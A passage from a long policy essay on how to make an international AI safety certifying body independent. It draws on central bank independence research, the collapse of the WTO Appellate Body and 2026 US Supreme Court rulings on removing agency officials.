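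Jung and colleagues trace most of the effect to three groups of statutory provisions: those on policy and disputes with the government, those that set clear objectives, and those that limit lending. The rules on governors and boards contribute less. Tenure rules may still matter, because parliaments usually change several parts of a statute together, which makes the effects hard to separate. Even so, the finding is a reason not to spend all the negotiating effort on who sits on the board.

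Much less is known about what happens when governments take independence away. In a policy brief on the same research, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque count 76 countries where the index fell at some point, but only 15 with large reversals. Money growth rose after the large reversals, possibly by more than it had fallen after reforms, but with so few cases the result is not statistically significant.

### How governments get round the law

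*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) explains why the same statute can work in one country and fail in another. Rulers who face very few constraints can ignore the new law, and where constraints are already strong, policy was probably not badly distorted to begin with. Reform should therefore do most good in countries whose leaders are constrained enough to respect a law but not enough to set good policy without one. Rogoff, in a passage reprinted in Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*, makes the related point that the letter of the law means little without political support.

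The 2008 paper also describes a "seesaw effect", in which a government that loses control of one policy distorts another. For example, a government that can no longer print money to pay its supporters can increase spending instead. As evidence, Acemoglu and his co-authors found that government spending tended to rise in countries where central bank reform had reduced inflation.

Jung and colleagues use the same term for a more direct response, in which the government leaves the statute alone and regains control by appointing a loyal governor. Bolhuis and colleagues also cite some evidence for this, from work by Vasso Ioannidou and others that found more politically motivated appointments where reforms had given central banks more operational independence. This makes sense, since a government has more to gain from choosing the governor when the governor has real power.

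Governments could use either response to get round a certifying body. A government that wanted to end exclusivity could press for a higher computing threshold, which would free most developers from the ban without any certificate. A government that wanted to keep exclusivity could let the body certify and then use export controls on AI chips to stop anyone else from competing. In either case, the verdict would be free from interference but would have little effect. The treaty would have to restrict these substitutes as well, or at least make governments explain them in public.

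### Changes of governor as a test of actual independence

Statutes rarely change, but central banks get new governors every few years, so Bolhuis and colleagues study changes of governor. They classified each of 132 changes at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024 as politically motivated or routine. Eleven of the banks are in advanced economies and 17 are in emerging markets.

The three researchers first classified as routine every change of governor that followed clear rules, unless a news report beforehand mentioned government displeasure with the old governor or political favour towards the new one. Each then read the coverage of the remaining cases independently. They also counted a change as routine if they all agreed that a personal scandal had caused the departure, and classified the rest as politically motivated.

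In India in 2016, for example, Raghuram Rajan left after his first term, although every governor over the previous two decades had received an extension. He had been under public attack for weeks, so the change counts as political. In Switzerland in 2012, Philipp Hildebrand resigned over his wife's currency dealings, which had nothing to do with what the government wanted from monetary policy, so his departure counts as routine. The definition also covers cases where a governor's term ends on schedule and the government then picks an ally, which a count of early dismissals would miss.

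By this test, 50 of the 132 changes (38 per cent) were politically motivated. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies. In four countries at least three-quarters of the changes were political, while 11 countries had none. The two groups of governors differ in background and in how forecasters react to them:

| | Politically motivated change | Routine change |
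|---|---|---|
| New governors who belonged to a political party when they took office | 30% | 4% |
| New governors with a doctorate | 34% | 60% |
| Average time the outgoing governor had served | 3.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Rise in the policy interest rate that forecasters expect for each extra point of expected inflation | about 0.5 points | 0.73 points |
| Rise in three-year inflation expectations after inflation comes in one point higher than forecast | 0.16 points | 0.06 points |

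The last two rows show a loss of trust. Forecasters expect a political appointee to react less to inflation, and they are quicker to conclude that unexpected inflation will last.

Bolhuis and colleagues estimate the effects of the appointments by comparing each country after the announcement with countries that had no change of governor around that time, allowing for earlier inflation, growth, interest rates and exchange rates. After a politically motivated change, short-term interest rates fell, actual and expected inflation rose, and economic growth increased for a while. Forecasters did not expect bigger budget deficits, so government spending probably wasn't the reason. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that interference gives politicians what they want in the short run.

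The long-term damage depends on whom the government appoints. Bolhuis and colleagues call governors "orthodox" if they rely on conventional tools and keep monetary policy separate from the government's finances, and "unorthodox" if they are more willing to experiment or to coordinate with the finance ministry. For each change of governor, the researchers compared the country with a weighted mix of other countries where inflation had followed a similar path. In the two years after a political appointment of an unorthodox governor, expected inflation five years ahead rose by about 1 percentage point more than in the comparison group. After a political appointment of an orthodox governor, it barely moved. Long-term growth expectations did not improve in either case.

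This contrast is less secure than it looks. Only 18 of the political appointees were unorthodox. The researchers also decided who was unorthodox using press coverage from a governor's whole term, which a language model had collected. A governor who presided over rising inflation may have been called unorthodox partly because of it. The classification of political motives avoids this problem because it uses only reports from around the time of the change.

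Across the 28 central banks, Bolhuis and colleagues found no relationship between legal independence and the share of political changes. Legal independence also did not track how well expectations were anchored, meaning how close long-term inflation expectations stayed to the official target. Expectations were less well anchored where more changes were political, exceeding the target by about 1 percentage point where most were political and by over 2 points where nearly all were.

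This can be reconciled with the ECB working paper, because Jung and colleagues found that legal reforms had most of their effect before 2001, when many countries were starting from weak statutes. Lagarde (2026) says in *When It Matters Most* that more than four out of five central banks were operationally independent by the turn of the millennium. Once most countries have a reasonable statute, the remaining differences probably come from how governments behave.

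Jung and colleagues also tested whether money growth rises when governors change more often or leave before their term ends, and found no evidence that it does. Such counts don't separate political removals from retirement or illness, and they miss cases where a government waits for a term to end and then appoints an ally. Anyone monitoring a certifying body should therefore ask why each member left and why the government chose the successor, as well as how often members are replaced.

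### How often governments apply pressure

A government doesn't need to replace an official who gives in to pressure. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Carola Binder (2021) used market intelligence reports to measure how often governments put pressure on central banks. According to Jung and colleagues' summary of her results, around 10 per cent of 118 central banks faced political pressure in an average year during the 2010s, including some with strong legal independence. Greater pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

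If every central bank had the same independent ten per cent chance of facing pressure each year, 65 per cent would face it at least once in ten years and 88 per cent in twenty. The true shares are probably lower, because pressure tends to recur in the same countries. But Binder could count only reported pressure, so her data would miss a private telephone call to the chair.

Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan studied whether populist politics makes central banks more vulnerable. Populists typically contrast a united people with a self-serving elite, and they can easily portray an unelected central bank as part of that elite. Using annual data for around 60 countries from 1996 to 2018, the researchers measured how populist the rhetoric of each country's parties was. They followed each country over time so that lasting differences between countries would not distort the result.

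When populism rose within a country, legal independence tended to fall, by an estimated 4.6 percentage points on Romelli's index and 11.7 points on Garriga's. The direction is fairly credible because both indices show a drop, but the size of the drop clearly depends on how one scores a statute. Populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor before the end of the legal term.

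Scheurer and colleagues suggest that governments avoid dismissing governors because it is highly visible and can alarm investors or provoke resistance in parliament or the courts. Public attacks and threats carry less risk, and earlier research suggests that central banks often give in to them. Another explanation is that rules against dismissal work, and that governments try to change the bank's statute because they can't easily remove its governor. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a governor's survival in office is weak evidence that the bank is still independent.

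### Regulators

A certifying body would resemble a safety regulator more than a central bank, but researchers know less about regulators. They can use inflation rates to compare central banks, but have no similar measure for comparing a food inspectorate with a telecoms authority. They often have to infer a regulator's actual independence from who runs it and how long those people stay.

The political scientists Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) that regulatory agencies with more formal independence also tended to have more independence in practice. This result is more encouraging than the comparison of central banks after 2000, and it is a reason to draft the statute carefully.

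Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), a study of about 700 senior appointments in 16 West European countries, found, however, that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed in agencies with greater formal independence. Ioannidou and her co-authors found much the same pattern in central banks, which makes it less likely to be specific to monetary policy. Party ties do not prove that an official takes orders, and a loyal appointee may become more independent in office. But a government that is about to lose day-to-day control of an agency has an obvious reason to appoint someone it trusts.

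Regulators also lack one protection that central banks have. If a president threatens a central bank governor, investors may sell the country's bonds within hours, which raises the government's borrowing costs. No market would react so quickly if ministers threatened the members of a certifying body, so the finding that populists rarely dismiss governors early may not apply to such a body. Something else would have to deter interference, such as a rule letting other states resume their own AI programmes if a government broke the body's statute. That penalty would itself be dangerous, so governments might hesitate to use it.

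### Lessons for design and signs of quiet erosion

The treaty's protections are worth negotiating carefully, but governments should not expect them to work immediately. The ECB began in 1998 with one of the most protective legal frameworks in the world. Lagarde, its president, says that this gave it no credibility at the time, and that establishing trust took a quarter of a century of decisions. A certifying body that opened only a year before its first serious review would have no chance to build trust this way. Governments could set it up when the consortium starts and have it make smaller rulings first, such as whether a particular model has passed an agreed test. Outsiders could then judge its conduct before it rules on exclusivity.

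The central bank studies rely on governments nearly always pressing in one direction, towards lower interest rates, so researchers know what interference looks like in the data. If a certifying body faced pressure from both directions, its errors could cancel out in an average and it would look unbiased. An evaluator would need to examine individual decisions and the pressure that came before each one.

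Independence can also erode without any formal attack. Schnabel (2026), in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, argues that heavy public debt can stop a central bank from raising interest rates because the government could not afford the higher interest payments. Fragile banks can have the same effect, since higher rates might cause a financial crisis. The law still allows the central bank to raise rates, but doing so would do too much damage. Lagarde reports that actual independence has deteriorated over the past decade in almost half of the central banks in a group of countries that produce 75 per cent of world output. Her source is a 2020 paper, so the decline began before the recent disputes over the Federal Reserve.

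Scheurer and colleagues recommend that analysts watch for changes in the law, the wording of the mandate, appointment rules, reporting requirements and limits on financing the government. Most of these signs, and the economic pressures that Schnabel describes, have a plausible counterpart in a certifying body:

| Sign of erosion at a central bank | Possible counterpart at a certifying body |
|---|---|
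| Parliament rewords the mandate or adds new objectives | Member states add a goal such as national competitiveness to the safety standard |
| The government changes the appointment rules | One state gains a larger say in nominations |
| New reporting duties bring the bank closer to ministers | The body has to show draft findings to governments before it publishes them |
| Politicians repeatedly describe the bank as an enemy of the people | Officials describe every refusal as an attack on growth, or every certificate as a betrayal |
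| Public debt makes higher interest rates unaffordable | Governments borrow against the consortium's future profits, so that ending exclusivity would cause a budget crisis |

Each of these changes could have an innocent explanation. A new reporting duty, for instance, may improve accountability. The treaty could require governments to announce such changes well in advance and give reasons, so that outsiders could look for a pattern.

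Outsiders could also adapt the method that Bolhuis and colleagues used with economic forecasters. Every year, independent AI researchers could receive several invented case files, some with strong evidence of safety and some with weak evidence, and predict how the body would rule on each. If the researchers trust the body to follow the evidence, their predictions should differ sharply between strong and weak files. If that difference shrank after a new chair took office, it would mean the researchers now expected the evidence to matter less. They could be mistaken about the chair, but the body would have a measurable reason to explain itself before its next real verdict.

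## Appointing members and setting their terms

A government that cannot give orders to a certifying body can still try to fill it with people who will do what the government wants without being told. The treaty therefore has to specify who proposes members, who approves them, who is ineligible, how long members serve and how vacancies are handled. These rules differ widely between the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a tribunal that heard appeals in trade disputes until 2019.

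| | Federal Reserve Board of Governors | ECB Executive Board | WTO Appellate Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Who appoints | The president, with the Senate's consent | Euro area heads of state or government, by a large majority | All WTO members, by consensus |
| Term | 14 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Second term | Not after a full term | No | Yes, one |

### Nomination and confirmation

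In the United States, voters can see who is responsible for choosing Federal Reserve governors, because the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. But the Senate can only accept or refuse the president's nominees, and seats can stay empty for a long time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) records as many as four vacancies at once on the seven-member board. By the dates it lists, the board has had all seven governors about 40 per cent of the time since August 1979.

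The ECB's procedure involves more people. Under Article 283 of the EU treaty (EUR-Lex), national ministers recommend candidates, and the heads of state or government appoint them after consulting the European Parliament and the bank's Governing Council. At least 16 of the 21 euro countries, with at least 65 per cent of the euro area's population, must vote in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *ECB executive board appointment procedure*, so no single government can block an appointment. The campaign group Positive Money objects that finance ministers bargain over candidates behind closed doors, and that by convention Germany, France, Italy and Spain always hold seats.

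A similar convention would do more harm at a certifying body. If everyone knew that one seat belonged to the United States and another to China, people would read each member's vote as the position of that member's government, and the members might come to see their votes that way too.

An independent panel could nominate candidates instead. National science academies and safety regulators might each supply names for a standing list, and a lottery could draw a new panel from it for every vacancy, which would leave lobbyists little time to influence the panellists. The panel would publish a ranked list of three candidates. Governments would then choose one by a qualified majority that included most of the consortium's members and most of the states that had given up their own AI programmes. Neither group could pack the body alone, though either could reject all three candidates.

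A selection panel is also open to political pressure, because someone has to choose its members. Governments would lobby the academies, and in some countries the academy is hardly independent of the state. A panel still makes interference harder, because a government would have to influence many possible panellists without knowing which of them would serve.

### Qualifications and ties to developers

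Legal qualifications for central bankers are loose. The ECB's members need recognised standing and professional experience in monetary or banking matters. Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act requires at least one governor who has worked in or supervised small community banks, and it allows no more than one from any Federal Reserve district. Criteria this broad exclude unqualified candidates, but a minister can still appoint a friend who meets them. The treaty could bar anyone who has recently held party or ministerial office, since Bolhuis and colleagues found that party members were far more common among politically motivated appointees. It could also copy the district rule and allow no more than one member from any country.

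Ties to AI developers are harder to deal with. Many of the people who understand advanced systems best learned about them by building them, and others depend on developers for grants or access to models. A long monopoly would leave even fewer experts without such ties. Excluding anyone who had ever worked for a developer could leave the body unable to check the consortium's explanations.

The Federal Reserve Act deals with a similar problem by separating experience from financial interest. A governor may not hold bank stock or be a bank officer or director, and must certify this under oath, but the law treats past work in a community bank as a qualification. The treaty could likewise accept former employees of AI developers who had sold their shares and given up any claim to future payments. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell, so the treaty might require the company to buy them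 back at an independent valuation. The rule would have to cover both the consortium and the firms it keeps out of the market, because they would profit from opposite certification decisions.

Selling shares in a developer does not remove a member's old loyalties or their habit of trusting methods they helped invent. A cap might help, such as allowing at most three of nine members to have worked for any developer in the previous five years. The other six need not all be AI researchers. People who have ruled on the safety of reactors or aircraft know how applicants hide weak evidence, and a good statistician can tell whether a test supports the claim based on it.

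The small pool is also less of a constraint when a body needs few new members. With nine seats and nine-year terms, it needs one a year, so the panel would have to find three credible candidates annually. Staffing a whole inspectorate with people who had no ties would be much harder.

Many tribunals handle conflicts of interest by asking a judge to step aside from a particular case, which works when there are plenty of cases and other judges. A member of the certifying body who had to step aside from the verdict on exclusivity would miss the decision the body exists to make, so candidates have to be screened for conflicts before appointment. Outside work can also create new ties during the term. The ECB's statute, in the copy on Lexaris, requires board members to work full time and forbids any other occupation, paid or unpaid, without a special exemption. The same rule at a certifying body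 would stop a member from keeping a part-time university post that a developer paid for.

### Term length and the arithmetic of staggering

Long terms let members outlast the governments that chose them. Congress lengthened the terms of Federal Reserve governors from ten years to twelve in 1933 and to fourteen in 1935, according to the statute's notes on GovInfo, the US government's publications site. The Federal Reserve says that long, staggered terms help protect the board from day-to-day political pressure. They do so only if governments cannot dismiss members before their terms end. President Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook in 2025, but the Supreme Court allowed her to stay while her case continued, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reports.

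Long terms have a particular drawback in AI, because technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. A specialist appointed to a nine-year term in 2017 would have started five years before ChatGPT appeared. Long terms also prolong the damage from a poor appointment. Nine years seems a reasonable compromise, provided that members have staff who work with current systems.

Staggered terms expire in different years, so that no single moment allows the whole board to be replaced. Suppose a body has *S* seats and terms of *T* years, with the expiry dates spread evenly. Then *S*/*T* seats fall vacant each year, and a bloc that controls every appointment will hold *k* seats after

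*k* × *T* / *S* years, rounded up to the next whole year.

With nine seats and nine-year terms, one seat comes up each year. A bloc that fills every open seat needs five years to gain a majority and seven years to hold seven seats. With three-year terms, three seats come up each year, so the bloc needs only two years for a majority and three years for seven seats.

| Arrangement for nine seats | Vacancies each year | Years to three seats | Years to five seats | Years to seven seats |
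|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-year terms | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Three-year terms | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nine-year terms, plus one early resignation a year | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The column for three seats matters if a certificate needs seven of nine votes, because three members could then block it. With nine-year terms, a bloc that wanted to prolong exclusivity would then need three years to gain enough seats, while a bloc that wanted to end it would need seven.

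The last row of the table assumes that one member a year leaves early and that the bloc fills that seat too. This is roughly what happens at the Federal Reserve. Its terms are scheduled to expire one at a time, every two years, but governors since 1936 have served an average of 6.8 years and a median of 5.2, according to the Congressional Research Service. With seven seats, that average means a seat opens about once a year, twice as often as scheduled. Some governors served briefly because they were only finishing someone else's term, but those partial terms exist because an earlier governor left.

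President Jimmy Carter's appointments show the effect. On the legal schedule, a president who took office in January 1977 would have filled two seats in four years and would not have filled a fourth until January 1984. Carter appointed six governors in his single term. According to the service dates in the report, his appointees held four of the seven seats by late July 1979, two and a half years into his term, and five by the following May.

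Nothing about this was improper, but a government that wanted faster turnover at a certifying body could offer its members better jobs. Staggered terms therefore protect the body only to the extent that its members are willing to stay.

### Renewal and the collapse of the WTO Appellate Body

Allowing a second term helps the body keep experienced members, may attract good candidates who prefer a shorter first commitment, and lets governments drop a poor performer without having to prove misconduct. But a member who wants to stay may try to please whoever controls the renewal. The WTO's experience shows how this can happen, and how a different fault in the appointment rules can do even more damage.

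The Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021) explains that the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body appointed all seven for four-year terms and could reappoint each of them once. The Dispute Settlement Body consists of all WTO members and made these appointments by consensus, so any government in it could block an appointment.

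The United States began to use this power under President Obama. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for its own nominee, Jennifer Hillman, and in 2014 it opposed Kenya's candidate, James Gathii. On 12 May 2016 it announced it would block a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, according to Good Authority's *The U.S. is causing a major controversy in the World Trade Organization*.

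Raja (2016), in *US stands alone in vetoing reappointment of Chang to AB*, describes the 23 May meeting at which governments argued about this decision. The United States objected to four rulings Chang had taken part in. It complained that more than two-thirds of the analysis in one of them, 46 pages, dealt with questions the tribunal did not need to answer. It said that in another, the tribunal had found a breach based on an argument neither side had made. The United States denied that the results had influenced its decision, but the evidence on this is mixed. It had won one of the four cases and was not a party to another, but the other two were successful Chinese challenges to American duties (*The Obama Administration's Attack on Appellate Body Independence Shows The Need*, 2016).

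Law360's *US Is Correct In Blocking WTO Appellate Body Appointment* (2016) defends the American position on the grounds that reappointment was never a right. The rules said only that a member "may be reappointed once". The United States maintained that governments' trust in the tribunal depended on its performance, so governments should be able to hold members to account for the views those members had endorsed.

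South Korea replied that members in their first term would now think about how powerful governments would see their rulings. It added that blaming one member was unfair because the tribunal's opinions were anonymous and collective. Former members of the Appellate Body warned, in a letter on the American Society of International Law's website, that choosing members by their legal doctrine would make the tribunal "a creature of political favor". South Korea's argument seems stronger. Judges should answer for exceeding their powers, but if every government has a veto, a judge has to satisfy each of them, and the governments with the most cases will object most often.

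Brazil suggested a single term of six or seven years. In October 2016, Brazil, India, South Korea and Mexico formally proposed one non-renewable term and left its length open. The EU, Indonesia and Switzerland supported the proposal. The United States answered that it would "fix something we don't agree is a problem" (Raja, 2016, *DSB holds second dedicated session on AB reappointment process*). Changing the rules required the agreement of all members, so the United States, which had used the veto, could also block its removal.

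WTO members later filled Chang's seat, but the Trump administration then blocked every appointment as terms expired, partly because it objected to Rule 15 of the tribunal's own procedures, which let members finish appeals after their terms ended. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018) complained that one former member was still hearing an appeal eight months after leaving and that another was working on five. The United States wanted governments to settle this question before they discussed replacements, but the tribunal needed its former members more the longer the seats stayed empty.

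On 11 December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal. Of the 13 appeals then pending, it completed three under Rule 15 and left the rest unfinished, according to *WTI Working Paper 01 2022* (2022). Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to block the ruling by appealing "into the void", because nobody can hear the appeal. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO's legal director counts 25 such appeals.

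The Biden and second Trump administrations have continued the blockade. *Trade* (Kanth, 2026) reports that 130 members asked in June 2026 to fill the vacancies and that the United States refused for the 98th time. It refused for the 100th time in September, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026). Some governments have set up an interim appeal arrangement as a substitute, but it binds only those who join. It has 61 members and has resolved two appeals so far, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

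Renewable terms let a government punish an individual member for past rulings, and the consensus rule for appointments let one government close the whole tribunal. The consensus rule was the worse fault, and the single term that Brazil proposed would not have fixed it. If the seven members had served single seven-year terms, with one term ending each year, a government that blocked every replacement would still have brought the tribunal below three members in five years. Better appointment rules would not have ended the underlying disagreement, which Japan said in 2016 was about the tribunal's proper role and had no easy fix. But if a majority could have appointed members, the United States would have had to persuade other governments instead of waiting for terms to run out.

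Blocking appointments to a certifying body would also favour any state that profited from exclusivity, because a body that could not meet could not issue the certificate that would end it. Such a state could reject every candidate until the body lost its quorum. With nine seats and a quorum of five, that would take five years if terms lasted nine years and two if they lasted three.

### Keeping the seats filled

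Holdover service is the simplest protection against a blockade. Federal Reserve governors remain in office after their terms expire until a successor arrives. Stephen Miran stayed on after January 2026 until Kevin Warsh replaced him in May. Each new term runs from the end of the previous one, so Warsh's term still ends in January 2040 and the delay doesn't disturb the staggering. The statute of the International Court of Justice has a similar rule and also requires outgoing judges to finish the cases they have begun.

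Rule 15 of the WTO Appellate Body's working procedures let former members finish appeals they were already hearing but not take new ones. The Appellate Body wrote the rule without the governments' explicit approval. According to USTR, India objected as early as 1996 that the rule let members continue after their terms expired if the Appellate Body notified governments, without needing their approval. A certifying body's founding treaty should therefore state whether members may finish cases after their terms end.

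Holdover, which lets members stay on after their terms end until a successor is appointed, also has drawbacks. Governments can remove a holdover member at any time by agreeing on a successor, which makes it harder for that member to give a verdict those governments dislike. A bloc that likes the current members would also have a reason to reject every replacement. Limiting holdover to one year would reduce both problems, but the body would then need another way to fill the seat.

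Appointments could be made by default. If governments had not chosen any of the panel's three candidates within, say, 90 days, the first-ranked candidate would take office automatically. A government that disliked this person would have to win a majority for one of the other two, since it could not prevent the appointment by refusing to cooperate. The WTO already uses a similar default for unappealed rulings, which it adopts unless every member agrees not to, but it never extended the idea to appointments.

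Governments may hesitate to accept the verdict of people they never approved. *Breaking the impasse of appointing members of the WTO Appellate Body* suggests a more modest fix for the WTO, in which its General Council would appoint fewer than the full seven members. The tribunal could then work again while governments that wanted reform kept some leverage. For a certifying body, default appointment seems better, but it has to be in the treaty from the start because the states that benefit from a veto will not give it up later.

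Early resignations need a separate rule. If each replacement receives a fresh nine-year term, three resignations in one year would lead to three terms expiring together nine years later. The Federal Reserve avoids this by having replacements serve only the rest of the departing governor's term. But they may then receive a full term of their own, so a governor filling the last two years of someone else's term has the same reason to please the president as Chang had to please the United States.

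A certifying body could appoint a reserve member alongside each full member. If the full member left early, the reserve would serve the remaining years and could not stay for another term. Current governments would no longer gain an extra appointment by persuading a member to resign, because earlier governments would have chosen the reserve. Reserves would have to avoid conflicts of interest for years without knowing whether they would ever serve, so the body would probably have to pay them a retainer.

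### Employment after office

Members limited to a single term can't seek reappointment, but most will still want another job. That would give them a reason to certify if they hoped to join a company that the ban keeps out of the market, or to refuse if they hoped to join the consortium.

The Federal Reserve Act bars governors from working for a member bank for two years after they leave, but exempts anyone who has served a full term. This exemption rewards governors for staying, which helps keep appointments staggered. The same exemption would be risky at a certifying body, where a member might vote on exclusivity in the last month of a term and join one of the newly freed companies the next month. The certifying body should apply the ban to all members, and could reward those who stay with a larger pension instead.

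If the ban lasted three years, former members would need an income from the body. With one departure a year, it would be paying three people at any time, and with two, six. This would cost little compared with what a company might offer for a favourable vote. Former members could still teach, publish research or work for organisations that took no money from developers.

The ban should also cover ministerial posts, ambassadorships and other appointments that a government controls. Even a long list of banned posts would miss some favours, such as a contract for a relative's firm, so members might have to publish their income and their family's business interests until the ban ended. Rules this strict would deter some good candidates, especially younger researchers whose skills lose value quickly outside a laboratory. Older candidates would worry less about their next job, but fewer would have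 recent experience building and testing advanced models.

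## Protecting members against removal and personal retaliation

Long terms for the certifying body's members should be backed by a rule of for-cause removal, which lets governments dismiss an office-holder for stated reasons such as misconduct but not for disagreement. How well the rule works depends on details that rarely get attention until someone tries to dismiss a member. A government that cannot dismiss a member may instead target that member's bank account, travel or family.

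### The parts of a removal rule

The grounds for removal can be narrow or broad. The founding statute of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, let a president dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The Federal Reserve Act allows removal "for cause" without listing specific grounds. A short list makes it harder to invent a charge, but real misconduct may fall outside it.

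Someone must also decide whether the grounds for removal exist. Both American laws leave this to the president, who gets to fill the seat of any member who leaves. A judge of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can be removed only if all the other judges agree that he or she no longer meets the conditions for office. The International Criminal Court (ICC) requires two votes, one by two-thirds of the other judges and one by two-thirds of the member states. Requiring both makes a wrongful dismissal less likely, since governments may want to remove a judge who has ruled against them. But it also lets either group protect a guilty judge, and judges may be reluctant to condemn a colleague.

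Notice and a hearing let the accused member learn the charge and the evidence, and respond before anyone decides. Court review then prevents the accuser from making the final decision. The rule must also specify whether the member stays in office during the court case, which can take months or years. A dismissed member who later won in court would have missed any vote on exclusivity that the certifying body held during that time.

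### Trump v. Slaughter and the end of protection at most US agencies

For 90 years, American law allowed Congress to protect agency heads in this way. President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, in 1933 without giving any of the three permitted reasons. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary and won. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress could restrict removal because the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and used none of the president's executive power.

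The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats, in March 2025. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of anything.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power act on his behalf, and that voters can hold him responsible for those officials' actions only if he can remove them. He argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789. Under about 80 statutes, the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts considered all of this executive work. He also doubted that independence produces neutral expertise, because an agency that does not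 depend on the president often ends up depending on Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 ruling to build agencies. She repeated that ruling's observation that officials cannot be depended on to resist someone who can remove them at will. She admitted that neither she nor the majority knew whether direct presidential control would produce better government, and she saw that uncertainty as a reason to leave the choice to elected politicians.

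Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but saw a danger in the result. Congress gave these agencies large powers to make rules and judge cases because it believed they would be independent, and the president now controls those powers. Congress could pass a bill to take them back, but a president would probably veto the bill.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Miotti's example of how to certify safety, is such a commission. Staff may be at risk too. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and contained no exception for civil servants, although other precedents still protect them.

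### Trump v. Cook and the Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board while her case continued. No president before Trump had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. On 20 August 2025, William Pulte, the head of a federal housing agency, published a letter accusing Cook of claiming two homes at once as her main residence in 2021 to get cheaper mortgages. Less than half an hour later, Trump demanded her resignation on social media. Five days after that, he wrote to tell her she was fired. She denied the accusation and sued.

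The government argued that courts could not review the president's judgement of what counts as cause. Roberts, again writing for the majority, answered that the statute lets the president make the decision, but not for any reason he likes, so judges must be able to interpret the word "cause".

The two sides also disagreed about how serious a cause had to be. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, unless it was merely a disagreement about policy. Cook argued that only poor performance in office or ineligibility for it counted, which would rule out anything she had done as a private person in 2021. The Court rejected both readings and set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A judge should ask whether the charge shows that the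 governor is unfit for the post or is a pretext for appointing someone more agreeable. Roberts explained that if any past misstep were enough, every governor would think about that before voting.

The government's third argument was that a court could award back pay at the end of the case but could not keep Cook in office until then. The majority replied that this rule would let a president remove a governor for an absurd reason and keep her out of office for as long as the lawsuit lasted.

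Cook won on a narrower point. The Court held that an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection has a right to notice and a hearing before removal. The hearing can be short and entirely in writing, but Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, which a social media post telling her to resign did not provide.

Roberts then explained why the Federal Reserve could keep a protection that the FTC had just lost. The founders had kept the First Bank of the United States, set up in 1791, out of the president's control because even a suspicion of political interference would damage its credit. The Second Bank followed the same model, and Roberts placed the Federal Reserve in that tradition.

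Four justices dissented, for different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas would have allowed the removal and considered the protection itself unconstitutional. He wrote that the early banks were largely private companies that did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, so they are poor precedents for a federal agency that does regulate. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, complained that the Court had taken nine months to answer hard questions that lower courts had barely considered, when a brief order would have been enough. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule for the FTC and an exception for the Federal Reserve. She also noted that the government had not challenged the protection, so nobody had argued the point.

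Barrett's question is hard to answer from the majority's reasoning. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for the exception, that doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the American economy and abroad. That may well be true, but this reason makes the protection depend on how much its loss would damage markets.

The ruling did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and it left the president free to try again with a proper hearing. The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Federal Reserve governor* quotes Trump's promise to "take appropriate action immediately" and Cook's statement that the charge was a pretext to punish her for resisting pressure over interest rates. CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reports that the White House has since told her Trump is considering firing her. A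 hearing therefore delays removal and puts the evidence on record. If Trump does fire her, whether she stays will depend on the meaning of "substantial threshold".

The Supreme Court has kept other officials out of office while their lawsuits continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) recounts that these included Slaughter and members of two labour and employment boards. In the labour cases, the Court reasoned that letting a dismissed official keep using executive power would harm the government more than being unable to work would harm the official. That test leaves out the harm to those who rely on the official's independence, which at a certifying body would include every state that had given up its own AI programme.

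### A national certifier or a treaty body

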